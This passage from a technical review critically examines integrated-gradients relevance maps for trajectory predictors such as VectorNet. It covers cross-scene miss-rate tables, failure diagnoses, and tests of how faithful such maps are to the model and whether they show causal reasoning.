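| Scene | Road | Map polylines | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS0 | On-ramp of a Chinese motorway | 71 | 76,439 | 20,402 |
| ZS2 | Main lanes of the same motorway | 71 | 45,618 | 19,384 |
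| OF | German roundabout | 113 | 10,839 | 1,999 |
| FT | American roundabout | 145 | 99,964 | 25,893 |
| GL | American intersection without traffic lights | 163 | 127,567 | 30,698 |
| MA | American intersection without traffic lights | 139 | 48,784 | 9,246 |

Each model received one second of history and forecast the next three seconds. Lu and colleagues left out one part of VectorNet's original training, in which the network reconstructs the hidden features of some polylines from the rest, because it improves accuracy by only 4 to 6 per cent. But Gao and colleagues had included this task in the original training to help the network capture how traffic and map interact, so leaving it out may have made these models less dependent on the map.

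Lu and colleagues then tested every model on all six scenes. The next table gives the miss rates as percentages, using their speed-dependent rule.

| Trained on | ZS0 | ZS2 | OF | FT | GL | MA | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS0 | 6 | 37 | 73 | 65 | 89 | 60 | 65 |
| ZS2 | 72 | 10 | 89 | 72 | 89 | 70 | 79 |
| OF | 84 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 75 | 38 | 58 |
| FT | 55 | 28 | 43 | 21 | 53 | 39 | 44 |
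| GL | 78 | 79 | 40 | 62 | 27 | 42 | 60 |
| MA | 91 | 34 | 57 | 34 | 64 | 20 | 56 |

On the scenes they were trained on, the models had miss rates between 6 and 46 per cent. The ZS2 model did worst on new roads, where its miss rate averaged 79 per cent, up from 10 per cent on its own scene. The FT model did best, with an average of 44 per cent on new roads. Lu and colleagues report 40 per cent for this model because they average over all six scenes, including the one it was trained on.

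Which model is best depends on the measure, though. Lu and colleagues define generalisability as retaining performance on data from elsewhere, and measure it by the loss of accuracy relative to the home scene. By that measure the OF model generalises best, because its miss rate rises by only 13 points. But it had little accuracy to lose, because it already missed 46 per cent of the time at home.

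The study's text gives the home miss rate at OF as 46.23 per cent, while its table of results gives 0.4553, but either figure is the highest of the six. Lu and colleagues offer two reasons for the high rate: OF has more pedestrians and cyclists in its traffic, and far fewer training examples. The first reason is weak. For every 100 vehicles, the test data contain 4.0 pedestrians and cyclists at OF, 4.5 at FT and 4.4 at MA, yet the models trained at FT and MA missed only about 20 per cent at home. The second reason fits the table much better. The GL and FT models were not trained on data from OF, the German roundabout, yet they missed less often there than the model that was.

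Lu and colleagues also report very low average and final displacement errors, but these do not support their conclusion that VectorNet keeps its accuracy for short forecasts even on unfamiliar roads. For the FT model forecasting at OF, they give a final error of 0.15 metres and a miss rate of 43 per cent. Every miss is off by at least 1 metre, so an ordinary average over the same cases could not be below 0.43 metres. The published formula explains the discrepancy because, read literally, it takes the smallest error over the examples in a batch rather than over several forecasts for one car, and so reports only the best forecast in each batch. Of the three measures, only the miss rate can be given much weight here.

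### Does a similar road help?

Lu and colleagues noticed that some models kept their accuracy on roads similar to those they were trained on, and called this "familiarity". The ZS0 model did better at ZS2 than at any other new scene, and the OF model did better at the other roundabout than at OF, where it was trained.

The pattern disappears when we read down the table's columns, which compare different models on the same test data. At ZS2, the model from the neighbouring on-ramp missed 37 per cent, while the FT model, trained at a roundabout on another continent, missed 28 per cent. At FT, the best model trained elsewhere came from the MA intersection rather than the German roundabout. In all six scenes, the best model trained elsewhere came from a different type of road.

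The ZS0 model had a miss rate of 37 per cent at ZS2, while the ZS2 model had a miss rate of 72 per cent at ZS0. These two motorway scenes share a map, so the difference must come from how the cars move and which part of the map surrounds them.

A label such as "roundabout" or "intersection" may be too coarse. MA and GL are both intersections, but cars approaching them behave quite differently. Zhan and colleagues describe MA as an all-way stop, where drivers who arrive together negotiate by inching forward. At GL, cars on the main road have the right of way and may pass at 40 kilometres an hour or more.

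A richer measure of similarity between datasets can predict how well a model will do on new data. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 24 trajectory datasets to summarise each scene as 32 numbers. They used these numbers to measure the distance between datasets, then trained predictors on each dataset and tested them on every other, covering all 552 ordered pairs. The distances correlated strongly with how well the predictors transferred. The measure also depends on direction, so it allows for pairs like ZS0 and ZS2, where transfer is better one way than the other.

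### Three failures read from the maps

To explain the misses, Lu and colleagues drew relevance maps for the squared forecast error. They used a baseline made mostly of noise and clipped the shading at the 99th percentile. They show three of the best forecasts and three failures they consider typical, which they call "ineffectiveness", "blindfold" and "disregard".

One of the good forecasts came from the ZS0 model at the FT roundabout. The border on the car's right is dark, and the model correctly predicts that the car will leave the ring. Lu and colleagues say that the relevance on this border promoted the correct forecast. However, the model, which was trained on a motorway ramp, missed 65 per cent of its forecasts at FT. One success chosen from the other 35 per cent does not show whether the model usually uses the border, or whether the border is just as dark when the forecast is wrong.

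The ZS2 model, trained on the main lanes of a motorway, made a poor forecast at an intersection even though the stop lines and "virtual" lines (lane edges with no paint on the road) were dark on the relevance map. Lu and colleagues reason that the model could not have learned how these line types relate to a car's path because they do not occur in the training data.

The architecture gives some support to this. If no stop line occurs in training, the entry for stop lines in the list of line types is always 0, so training has no signal for adjusting the weights that multiply it. Those weights stay close to their random starting values. When a stop line appears in a test, these arbitrary weights enter the calculation and may well have a large effect. The line's darkness could then be a result of the random starting weights, and a second training run from a different random start might leave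 the same line pale.

The map alone cannot establish any of this. Relevance measures how much an input changed the score, while the judgment "ineffective" is based on the forecast's outcome. If the forecast had been right, the same dark stop lines would have looked like evidence of skill, as the dark border did at FT. The map also doesn't show whether the stop lines' relevance was positive or negative. The remedy depends on this, because negative relevance means the stop lines pushed the forecast away from the truth, while positive relevance means they helped, but not enough.

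The text also attributes the picture to the ZS2 model, whereas the caption names a model trained at the MA intersection. That model would have seen stop lines in training, so the explanation would not hold. The text is probably right, because the caption gives no test scene for this panel, which suggests that some words are missing. The test scene is also missing for the disregard panel.

In the second failure, the model did not anticipate a car's left turn within the German roundabout. On the relevance map, the car's own history was much darker, meaning more relevant, than everything else. Lu and colleagues conclude that too much relevance on one or a few polylines misleads the model.

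Yet Lu and colleagues praise the FT forecast for its high relevance on one border, so concentration is not in itself a fault. Preferring concentration on the border to concentration on the history is sensible, but that judgement comes from knowing how to drive and where the car went, rather than from the map. A dominant history is not a reliable warning sign either, because history had the largest share of relevance in both of the models they examined more closely, including their best one.

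This example also has little to do with unfamiliar roads, because the model was forecasting at OF, the site it was trained on. It had the fewest training examples of any model in the study, so a simpler explanation is that its training data included too few cars going round the ring for it to forecast the manoeuvre.

The third failure, **disregard**, occurred when the GL model forecast a turn at MA. (The caption again names MA as the training scene.) The model predicted the driver's intention correctly, but its path strayed from the lanes. On the relevance map, the road border on the right was pale, while a vehicle at the upper right, which Lu and colleagues consider irrelevant, was dark. They infer that the model disregarded the border even though its training data contained borders.

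This diagnosis is the most specific of the three, and the shape of the forecast is consistent with it, since a model that does not use lane edges could be expected to predict a path that leaves the lanes. But a border can also look pale because relevances cancel within a vector or are spread over many vectors. The vehicle may also be dark for another reason: at an all-way stop, another car can affect when the target moves off, and an error-based score counts errors in timing as well as direction.

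A comparison with successful forecasts would help most. The GL model got 58 per cent of its forecasts at MA right. Suppose the outer border was pale in 70 per cent of the failed turns. Its paleness would not explain the failures if it was equally common in the successful turns, but the diagnosis would be much more plausible if only 20 per cent of those had a pale border. Lu and colleagues illustrate each type of failure with one scene and do not report how often it occurred, so the three names are best treated as hypotheses about particular forecasts.

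### Which inputs received the relevance?

Lu and colleagues averaged relevance over many test cases at GL. They compared their best model, FT, with their worst, ZS2.

| Model | Target's history | Other agents | Map | Miss rate at GL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS2 (motorway) | 68% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| FT (roundabout) | 58% | 26% | 16% | 53% |

They suggest that a model trained on a simple motorway can forecast well by extending the target's past motion and following the surrounding traffic, so it learns to neglect the map and then fails at an intersection. They think the more varied traffic of a roundabout teaches a model to balance its inputs better. The test scene is the same for both models, so the number of map lines cannot account for the difference, and their explanation fits what one would expect of motorway data.

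The size of the shares is harder to interpret. In a linear model with this kind of score and baseline, the average relevance of an input grows with the square of its weight. A relevance ratio of 68 to 4 would then correspond to a ratio of about 4 to 1 in influence on the forecast, and a relevance ratio of 58 to 16 would correspond to about 2 to 1. VectorNet is not linear, but the example shows why a 4 per cent share for the map does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the road.

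In both of Lu and colleagues' models, the map received less relevance than the other agents. This ranking also differs from the accuracy gains that Gao and colleagues measured for VectorNet, where the map helped more than the other agents did (three times as much on Waymo's own driving data). The two results can both be right, because Gao and colleagues used data from different roads and added the map first, so its measured gain included the benefit of any information that the map and the traffic share. Still, a low relevance share is a poor guide to how useful the map could be to a model that learned to use it.

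The researchers also divided the relevance by feature. In both models, motion status (speed, heading and vehicle size) had the most relevance, followed by the start and end coordinates of the vectors. Relevance was again more balanced in the FT model, with more on the type of line. The text compares the FT model with ZS0, but the figure caption names ZS2.

Lu and colleagues treat this result as consistent with the shares by input type, but the two are hardly independent. Map vectors have only zeros in place of motion status, so a model whose relevance lies mostly on vehicles will tend to show a lot of it on motion status as well. Motion status could also come first partly because the baseline disturbs it more. Noise of size 1 shifts a coordinate by 1 metre but a heading, measured in radians, by 57 degrees, which is a much larger change. The baseline also sets the type of a line to zero instead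 of adding noise, so comparing type with coordinates mixes two ways of representing a missing input.

### A link that rests on two models

The study's most important claim is that a balanced weighting, with more relevance on the map, goes with better performance on new roads, but Lu and colleagues compare map shares for only two models. Even if the two quantities were unrelated, the better model would have the larger map share half the time. They had trained six models, and the probability of all six falling in the same order by map share and by miss rate by chance would have been 1 in 720. Westny and colleagues' 552 pairs indicate how much evidence can be gathered for such a claim.

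The two models differ in their training data as well as their map shares. The FT model had more than twice as many training examples. They came from a seven-armed roundabout with stop signs on six arms, where cars stop, wait, turn and push in, while the ZS2 model's examples came from the main lanes of a motorway. Zhan and colleagues note that FT and GL are both busy sites without explicit lane restrictions, so the FT model may have done well at GL because drivers behave similarly at both sites.

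None of these explanations is sufficient by itself. The GL model had the most training examples but came fourth on unfamiliar scenes, behind the OF model, which had a twelfth as many. If FT and GL were so alike, the GL model should have done well at FT, but it missed 62 per cent there, more than the models from MA and OF. The FT model was also the best of the models trained elsewhere in both motorway scenes, which look nothing like its training site. Something about the FT data seems to help a model on unfamiliar roads. The relevance shares suggest that it leads the model to use the map more, but variety in the cars' motion would fit the miss rates equally well.

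Later work by the same researchers, which didn't rely on relevance, again found that roundabout data transferred better than intersection data. In *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built a new predictor, GNeVA, and repeated the test across road types. At intersections, a model trained only on roundabouts had an average error of 0.56 metres for the best of six forecasts, the same as a model trained only on intersections. At roundabouts, the intersection model's error was 0.61 metres, against 0.44 for the roundabout model. Training on the full dataset, with its wider range of data, reduced the errors most, to 0.31 metres at intersections and 0.32 at roundabouts.

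In the 2024 study, the researchers also removed every lane from one FT scene and left the traffic in place. GNeVA's predicted endpoints gathered around the past track of the nearest car that the target might be following. This makes it more plausible that the ZS2 model, with its small map share, had learned to follow other cars, although the evidence comes from one scene and a different network.

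It is hard to learn much more from recorded sites, because they differ in layout, rules, traffic and amount of data all at once. Artificial scenes avoid this problem. *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing* (2023) generates road geometry and vehicle paths for three kinds of scenario and trains VectorNet on the combined data. With similar generated scenes, one could train one model on straight roads and another on curves, keeping the traffic and number of examples the same, and see whether the map share and the miss rate change together.

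Lu and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than when discussing individual maps. They write that their method can only show whether a model gives high relevance to features that matter for a correct forecast, and that it "fails to explain how the model deduces causal relationships from these correlations".

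## How can one check that a relevance map is faithful to the model?

A relevance map might correctly describe which inputs move the output even if it cannot explain how the model deduces causes. A map is faithful to the extent that its relevances match how the output responds when the inputs change.

A relevance map can satisfy completeness without being faithful to the model. Suppose the probability of an exit rises by 0.25 between the baseline and a scene with 2,270 vectors. Giving every vector a relevance of about 0.00011 produces the right total, and so does giving the whole 0.25 to a stop line behind the car. Completeness is a single equation for 2,270 unknown numbers, so infinitely many divisions satisfy it. Some evaluations still grade attribution methods by how closely the relevances add up to the change in output, a test that complete methods pass trivially, as Sarpong and Commey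 point out. A useful check has to change the model or the scene and measure the effect on the map or the forecast.

### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They randomised the weights in steps, from the output layer back towards the input, and after each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

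With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new maps, which compares the order of the relevances rather than their sizes, stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero for signed relevances almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and found that an analyst could mistake the resulting maps for legitimate ones.

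The resemblance comes from the factor x_i − x′_i, which does not depend on the weights. In a linear model with a zero baseline, random weights therefore produce a relevance map that is a noisy copy of the input.

In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly blamed dropping the signs and counting pixels that equal the baseline, which have zero relevance under any weights. Two random lists of positive numbers that share zeros in half their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-zero pixels of handwritten digits, the correlation between absolute relevances fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two different lists of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42, so the distance factor alone accounts for the remaining similarity.

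The same problem is worse in padded road scenes. With 200 real vectors and 800 empty slots, two unrelated sets of absolute relevances would have a rank correlation of 0.98. Removing the slots solves this, but the distance factor remains. With Lu and colleagues' noisy baseline, using the same draw for both maps makes them more alike, while using fresh draws makes even two maps of the same model differ. An analyst should therefore keep the draws fixed and work out, as Sundararajan and Taly did, how much similarity the draws alone produce.

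One can also leave the factor out for the comparison. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that leaving it out roughly halved the structural similarity between an image's maps before and after randomisation. For text, the maps changed greatly with or without the factor. Each word is represented by a long list of numbers, whose positive and negative relevances cancel when added up. A road vector has perhaps a dozen features, so some cancellation is likely, but less than for words. The study also found that randomised networks can be less smooth, in which case the integral needs more steps.

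Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because pure noise passes too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that uncorrelated maps score close to the lowest possible similarity. They also show why a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers discard an input, no set of weights above them can make it matter. In VectorNet, for example, a vector that supplies no maximum during pooling stays blank on the map however one randomises the decoder. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, also keep some of their old behaviour, and transformers are among them. Guided backpropagation, a method that fails Adebayo and colleagues' test, did better than integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues tested maps by blurring parts of the image. They advise against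 ranking methods by randomisation.

The choice of test scenes also matters. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) paired images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group, in this case the espresso. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while an untrained network's maps marked both objects. Yona and Greenfeld tested guided backpropagation and the plain gradient rather than integrated gradients, but the lesson also applies to roads. A busy junction with many irrelevant lines is a better test scene than an empty street with two borders.

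Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops the structural similarity score because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to a network for medical images. After full randomisation, the integrated gradients maps changed more than those of the other methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the maps before and after. Another method's maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 even though the most relevant tenth of each map overlapped barely more than expected by chance, so a single similarity measure can mislead. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to a weather forecasting model, which predicts quantities rather than classes. The maps faded as the randomisation went deeper and collapsed once it reached the layers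 that receive the input.

For a model that takes polylines as input, one would randomise the decoder, then the attention layers, then the sub-network for single vectors, and compare the signed relevances of the real vectors. The explained score should be something like the endpoint's sideways coordinate. With a squared-error score, the signs can flip just because random weights move the forecast past the true position.

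### Inserting and deleting inputs

Another check changes the scene while keeping the model fixed. An insertion test starts from the baseline and switches inputs to their real values, most relevant first, recording the output after each switch. If the map ranks the inputs well, the output should rise early. A deletion test starts from the real scene and switches inputs to their baseline values, beginning with those whose removal should lower the output most.

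For image classifiers, the usual measure is the area under this curve, because confidence runs from near zero to near one. A forecast has no such natural zero. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends:

area = Σ F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − (n + 1)/2 × [F(x) + F(x′)], for j = 0, …, n

Here x⁽ʲ⁾ is the scene after j of the n inputs have their real values. Suppose the score is how far to the right a path ends, in metres, and the history adds 2.2, the border 1.1 and another car −0.3. Restoring the inputs in that order takes the score from 0 to 2.2, 3.3 and 3.0. The straight line passes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the area between the two is 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5. The reverse order gives −2.5, and random orders average 0 because the effects add up. When inputs interact, the average for random orders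 can differ from 0, so one should run some for comparison.

Hama and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on house prices in Bangalore. Integrated gradients had an average insertion area of 0.572, against 0.628 for Kernel SHAP, a much slower method that estimates Shapley values, and −0.020 for random orders. The two methods were practically equal in the deletion test, and they were also close on data from particle collisions. These results are encouraging for regression in general, although a table with 38 columns is far smaller than a map with 2,000 vectors.

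The main objection is again that the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model. One pair of collision events produced a very large insertion area because the network responded very strongly to an artificial mixture of the two. The results also depend on the reference. When Hama and colleagues paired each event with a similar one, the insertion and deletion areas for integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.80, compared with −0.30 for random pairs.

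Retraining the model after each removal avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs, but the test then evaluates new models rather than the one the map explains. When Hama and colleagues did this, removing the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy barely more than removing other inputs. One explanation they offer is that the remaining inputs could replace the missing ones. Road data are prone to the same result because they store a car's speed twice.

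These tests also depend only on the order of the relevances, not their size. In the example, relevances of 100, 1 and −1 would give the same area because the order would not change. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* cites this limitation to explain why its method led by only 0.44 per cent on average in such tests.

Other measures don't necessarily agree. *DeepFaith* (2025) graded integrated gradients and other methods on ten measures of faithfulness, and the average rank of integrated gradients ranged from 4.8 to 7.8 across three tasks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes such disagreements to differences in which comparisons a test makes, how it assesses each one and how it combines the results. A claim that a relevance map is faithful therefore means little unless it names the test used.

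For an insertion test on a road map, it makes sense to add whole polylines, because adding single vectors would leave gaps in the borders. If the predictor accepts maps of any length, one can start with only the target's history, add polylines in order of their signed relevance, and plot the endpoint or the forecast's error after each addition. Testing one order on the German roundabout takes 114 runs. The relevances should be computed against the same reference as the test, an absent line, or a bad result may only reflect the mismatch. This is hard to do with integrated gradients, for the same reason that a yes/no mask gets no relevance. Jost and colleagues have run an insertion test on trajectory predictors, but with surrounding agents instead of polylines and Shapley values instead of integrated gradients.

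### Small changes to the scene

Relevance maps for two nearly identical scenes may differ even when the forecasts are nearly the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this often happens with images. They shifted every pixel of 512 photographs randomly up or down by 8 brightness levels. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most relevant pixels were still among the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less.

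Deliberate changes to the input distorted the relevance maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a lorry so that the relevance moved to a cloud above it, while the predicted class stayed the same. Of the methods they tested, integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but it was still possible.

An unstable map can still be faithful. To a first approximation, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. If H is large, the model's sensitivities differ between the two inputs, and both maps may be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point themselves. Instability does make the explanation less useful, because a reason that changes with measurement noise is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

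For road scenes, the size of the change has to be chosen carefully. Moving each end of a 2-metre border vector by a random 5 centimetres typically turns the vector by about 2 degrees, a quarter of the real bend between neighbouring vectors in the roundabout. Shifting the whole border by 5 centimetres preserves its shape. One would keep only the changes that leave the forecast almost the same, then compare the maps by vector and by polyline. Both comparisons are useful because of max-pooling. If two neighbouring vectors have values of 0.70 and 0.69, a tiny change can decide which of them supplies the maximum, and relevance then moves from one to the other while the border's total barely changes.

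### The impossibility theorem

Even if a map passes all these checks, an analyst cannot in general infer from a border's relevance what the model would do if the border moved a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The theorem's linearity condition applies when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input's relevance must then equal its relevance for that input's function alone. The theorem also assumes, first, that the input can vary continuously within some range around its actual value and that the baseline has a value outside this range. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside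 it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

A model with one input, the distance to a border on the right, illustrates why the theorem holds. The distance is 3 metres in the real scene and 0 at the baseline, and the score is how far to the right the path ends. By completeness, the relevance of this distance equals the score at 3 metres minus the score at 0.

| Model's behaviour near 3 metres | Score at 0 m | Score at 3 m | Relevance | Score at 3.5 m |
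|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores small shifts of the border | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves with the border | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Moves against the border | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Moves with the border | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.17 |

The top three models have the same relevance but each respond differently to the shift. The last model behaves exactly like the second near the real scene, yet its border has no relevance. These mismatches can persist with more inputs, because the score may still depend on this one alone, which by linearity would then have the same relevance as before.

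Formally, take any rule that uses only the relevances to decide between two behaviours. Its sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting one of them, and its specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model has the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does as well, with 0.5 for both. The plain gradient answers the question for small enough changes. In the ReLU example that motivated integrated gradients, the zero gradient correctly showed that a small further change would have no effect.

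The guarantee covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

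Under the theorem, a map may still be faithful, but an analyst cannot tell this from the relevances without knowing more about the model. If the model is known to be linear, for example, the relevances do reveal its behaviour. Completeness also holds, so with a straightened border in the baseline, the relevances still add up to the total effect of the bend. The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from a single map, so it doesn't directly cover comparisons of maps with many baselines.

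### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model. To learn whether the endpoint depends on a border's position, one can place the border at n random positions within a range of width δ and see whether the endpoint moves. If the model is sensitive enough to move it by at least ε somewhere in the range, and the endpoint never moves more than L metres per metre of border, the chance of detecting this is

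1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.1 metres, δ = 0.5 metres and L = 1, five runs give a 92 per cent chance and ten give 99 per cent. The main weakness is that nobody knows L exactly for a real predictor. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. Moving a border as a single object keeps this number small, but the analyst still has to choose changes that leave a plausible road.

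Such runs can also test the map itself. Testing each of the roundabout's 113 polylines in five positions takes 565 runs and measures each line's effect, which one can compare with its relevance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made this kind of comparison for 116 internal features of a language model. The relevances from integrated gradients correlated with the size of each feature's effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but did not correlate significantly with its direction.

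None of these evaluations tested integrated gradients on a predictor that takes vector maps as input. The image, medical, weather and language results are reasons for caution, but they don't show how faithful a dark border in a relevance map is to a network such as VectorNet or MTR.

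## Is high relevance evidence of causal reasoning about the scene?

Suppose a relevance map passes every check of faithfulness, so that a dark road border really does influence the forecast. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows why cars turn there. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- The border affects the model's forecast.
- The real edge of the road affects the driver.
- The model has learned how drivers respond to the edge of the road.

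Anyone who has the model can test whether the border affects the forecast by changing the border's coordinates and running the model again, but no experiment on the model can show whether the edge of the road affects the driver. The claim about learning is true if moving the edge of the road would change the forecast in roughly the same way as the driver's path.

A model's forecast can depend on a road border without the model having learned that drivers steer by it, so the usual inference from high relevance to causal reasoning is not valid, even though drivers do steer by the edge of the road. Lu and colleagues trained each of their models at a single site, where the map never changes. Because VectorNet centres the scene on the target car, the network can work out where on the site the car is from the border's coordinates. It can then learn that cars at this spot usually leave the ring.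 The border would have high relevance even though the network had learned nothing about what drivers do when a border bends.

Such mistakes are also common outside traffic. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data came about.

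### A light on the dashboard

A model's output can depend strongly on an input that has no effect on the human driver it learned from. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human. It sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on, and a faithful relevance map would then show high relevance for the light and low relevance for a pedestrian. But the light comes on only as a result of braking, so when the network itself drives, it fails to brake for the pedestrian.

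The researchers reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving simulation in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 for the other network, although both figures varied widely.

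A trajectory predictor is in a somewhat different position because it does not control the car it forecasts, so its errors do not change its later inputs. It can also make good use of effects, such as a driver slowing before a bend, which is a good sign of the coming turn. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard in the dashboard example as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Similarly, the bend is a common cause of the slowing and the turn. A predictor that relies on the slowing will be accurate for most cars, but it cannot anticipate the turn of a driver who has not slowed yet.

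One could test whether the light influences the driver by switching it on and off and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues base their remedy on such interventions. They train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs, then look for the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. They can't identify the right subset from accuracy on recorded data, because the network that copies the light also has low error on that data.

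### When the history and the map agree

The same difficulty arises whenever two inputs carry the same information. Let h be how far a car will move sideways over the next three seconds if it keeps turning as it is now, and let m be how far it will move if it follows the lane. Suppose every car in the training data has already begun to turn with its lane, so that h and m are always equal. Then every model of the form

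f = wh + (1 − w)m

makes the same forecasts on that data, whatever the value of w. The relevances differ, however. For h = m = 4 metres and a baseline of 0, the history gets 4w and the map gets 4(1 − w). The last column of the table shows what happens when a car has so far driven straight but its lane is about to bend, so that h = 0 and m = 4.

| w | Relevance of history | Relevance of map | Forecast when h = m = 4 | Forecast when h = 0, m = 4 |
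|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.6 |

If the driver follows the lane, the correct answer in the last column is 4. More training data of the old kind would not favour any row. In ordinary training by gradient descent, w depends on the random starting weights. Both weights receive the same correction at every step because their inputs are equal, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. The relevance map would then assign 70 per cent to the history because of the random start, not because of anything about drivers.

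In these linear models the relevance is at least a good guide to the model itself, since the map's relevance equals the forecast in the last column. Even that breaks down if we allow a curved term. Take the two models

f = (h + m)/2 + (h − m)²/8 and g = (h + m)/2 − (h − m)²/8

Wherever h and m are equal, the squared term and its slope are both 0. This is true all along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the scene (4, 4), so integrated gradients assigns the history and the map a relevance of 2 each in both models. The two models have identical relevance maps in every training scene, but their forecasts differ for the car that has not begun to turn: f forecasts 4 metres, which follows the lane, and g forecasts 0, which is straight ahead. To tell the models apart, one has to run them on a scene where h and m differ.

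Every car drives straight for a while before it turns, so real recordings contain some scenes of this kind and the agreement is never perfect. But if such scenes are rare, they add little to the average error, and training does little to correct a model that handles them badly.

### Dropping an input from the model or from the data

Shapley values compare the score with and without each input. If the map adds no information to the history, whether it should get any relevance depends on what "without" means. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes two ways of removing an input. Conditional removal averages the output over the values that the missing input takes in the data when the known inputs have their current values. Interventional removal averages the output over all values that the missing input takes in the data, regardless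 of the known inputs.

Their example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the model outputs 1. Its average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

| Removal | Expected output knowing only x₁ | Expected output knowing only x₂ | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
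|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With conditional removal, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. If x₁ were a car's turning and x₂ the bend of its lane, the road would appear relevant even though the model never used the map.

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal because an analyst can set one input of a program to any value and leave the others alone. Like interventional removal, integrated gradients always give an unused input a relevance of 0. The name "interventional" can mislead, because the analyst changes the numbers that enter the program, not the street. The researchers say explicitly that they are not discussing causes outside the computer. Interventional relevance is thus evidence only that an input affects the forecast.

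They also tested both kinds of removal on linear models, using each input's coefficient times its distance from its mean as the correct answer. This test was almost certain to support them, because the interventional Shapley value for a linear model is exactly that product, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

Chen and colleagues think neither kind of removal is right in general. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because it contains only features the model uses. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes, because it spread credit over correlated genes that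 a sparse model had left out.

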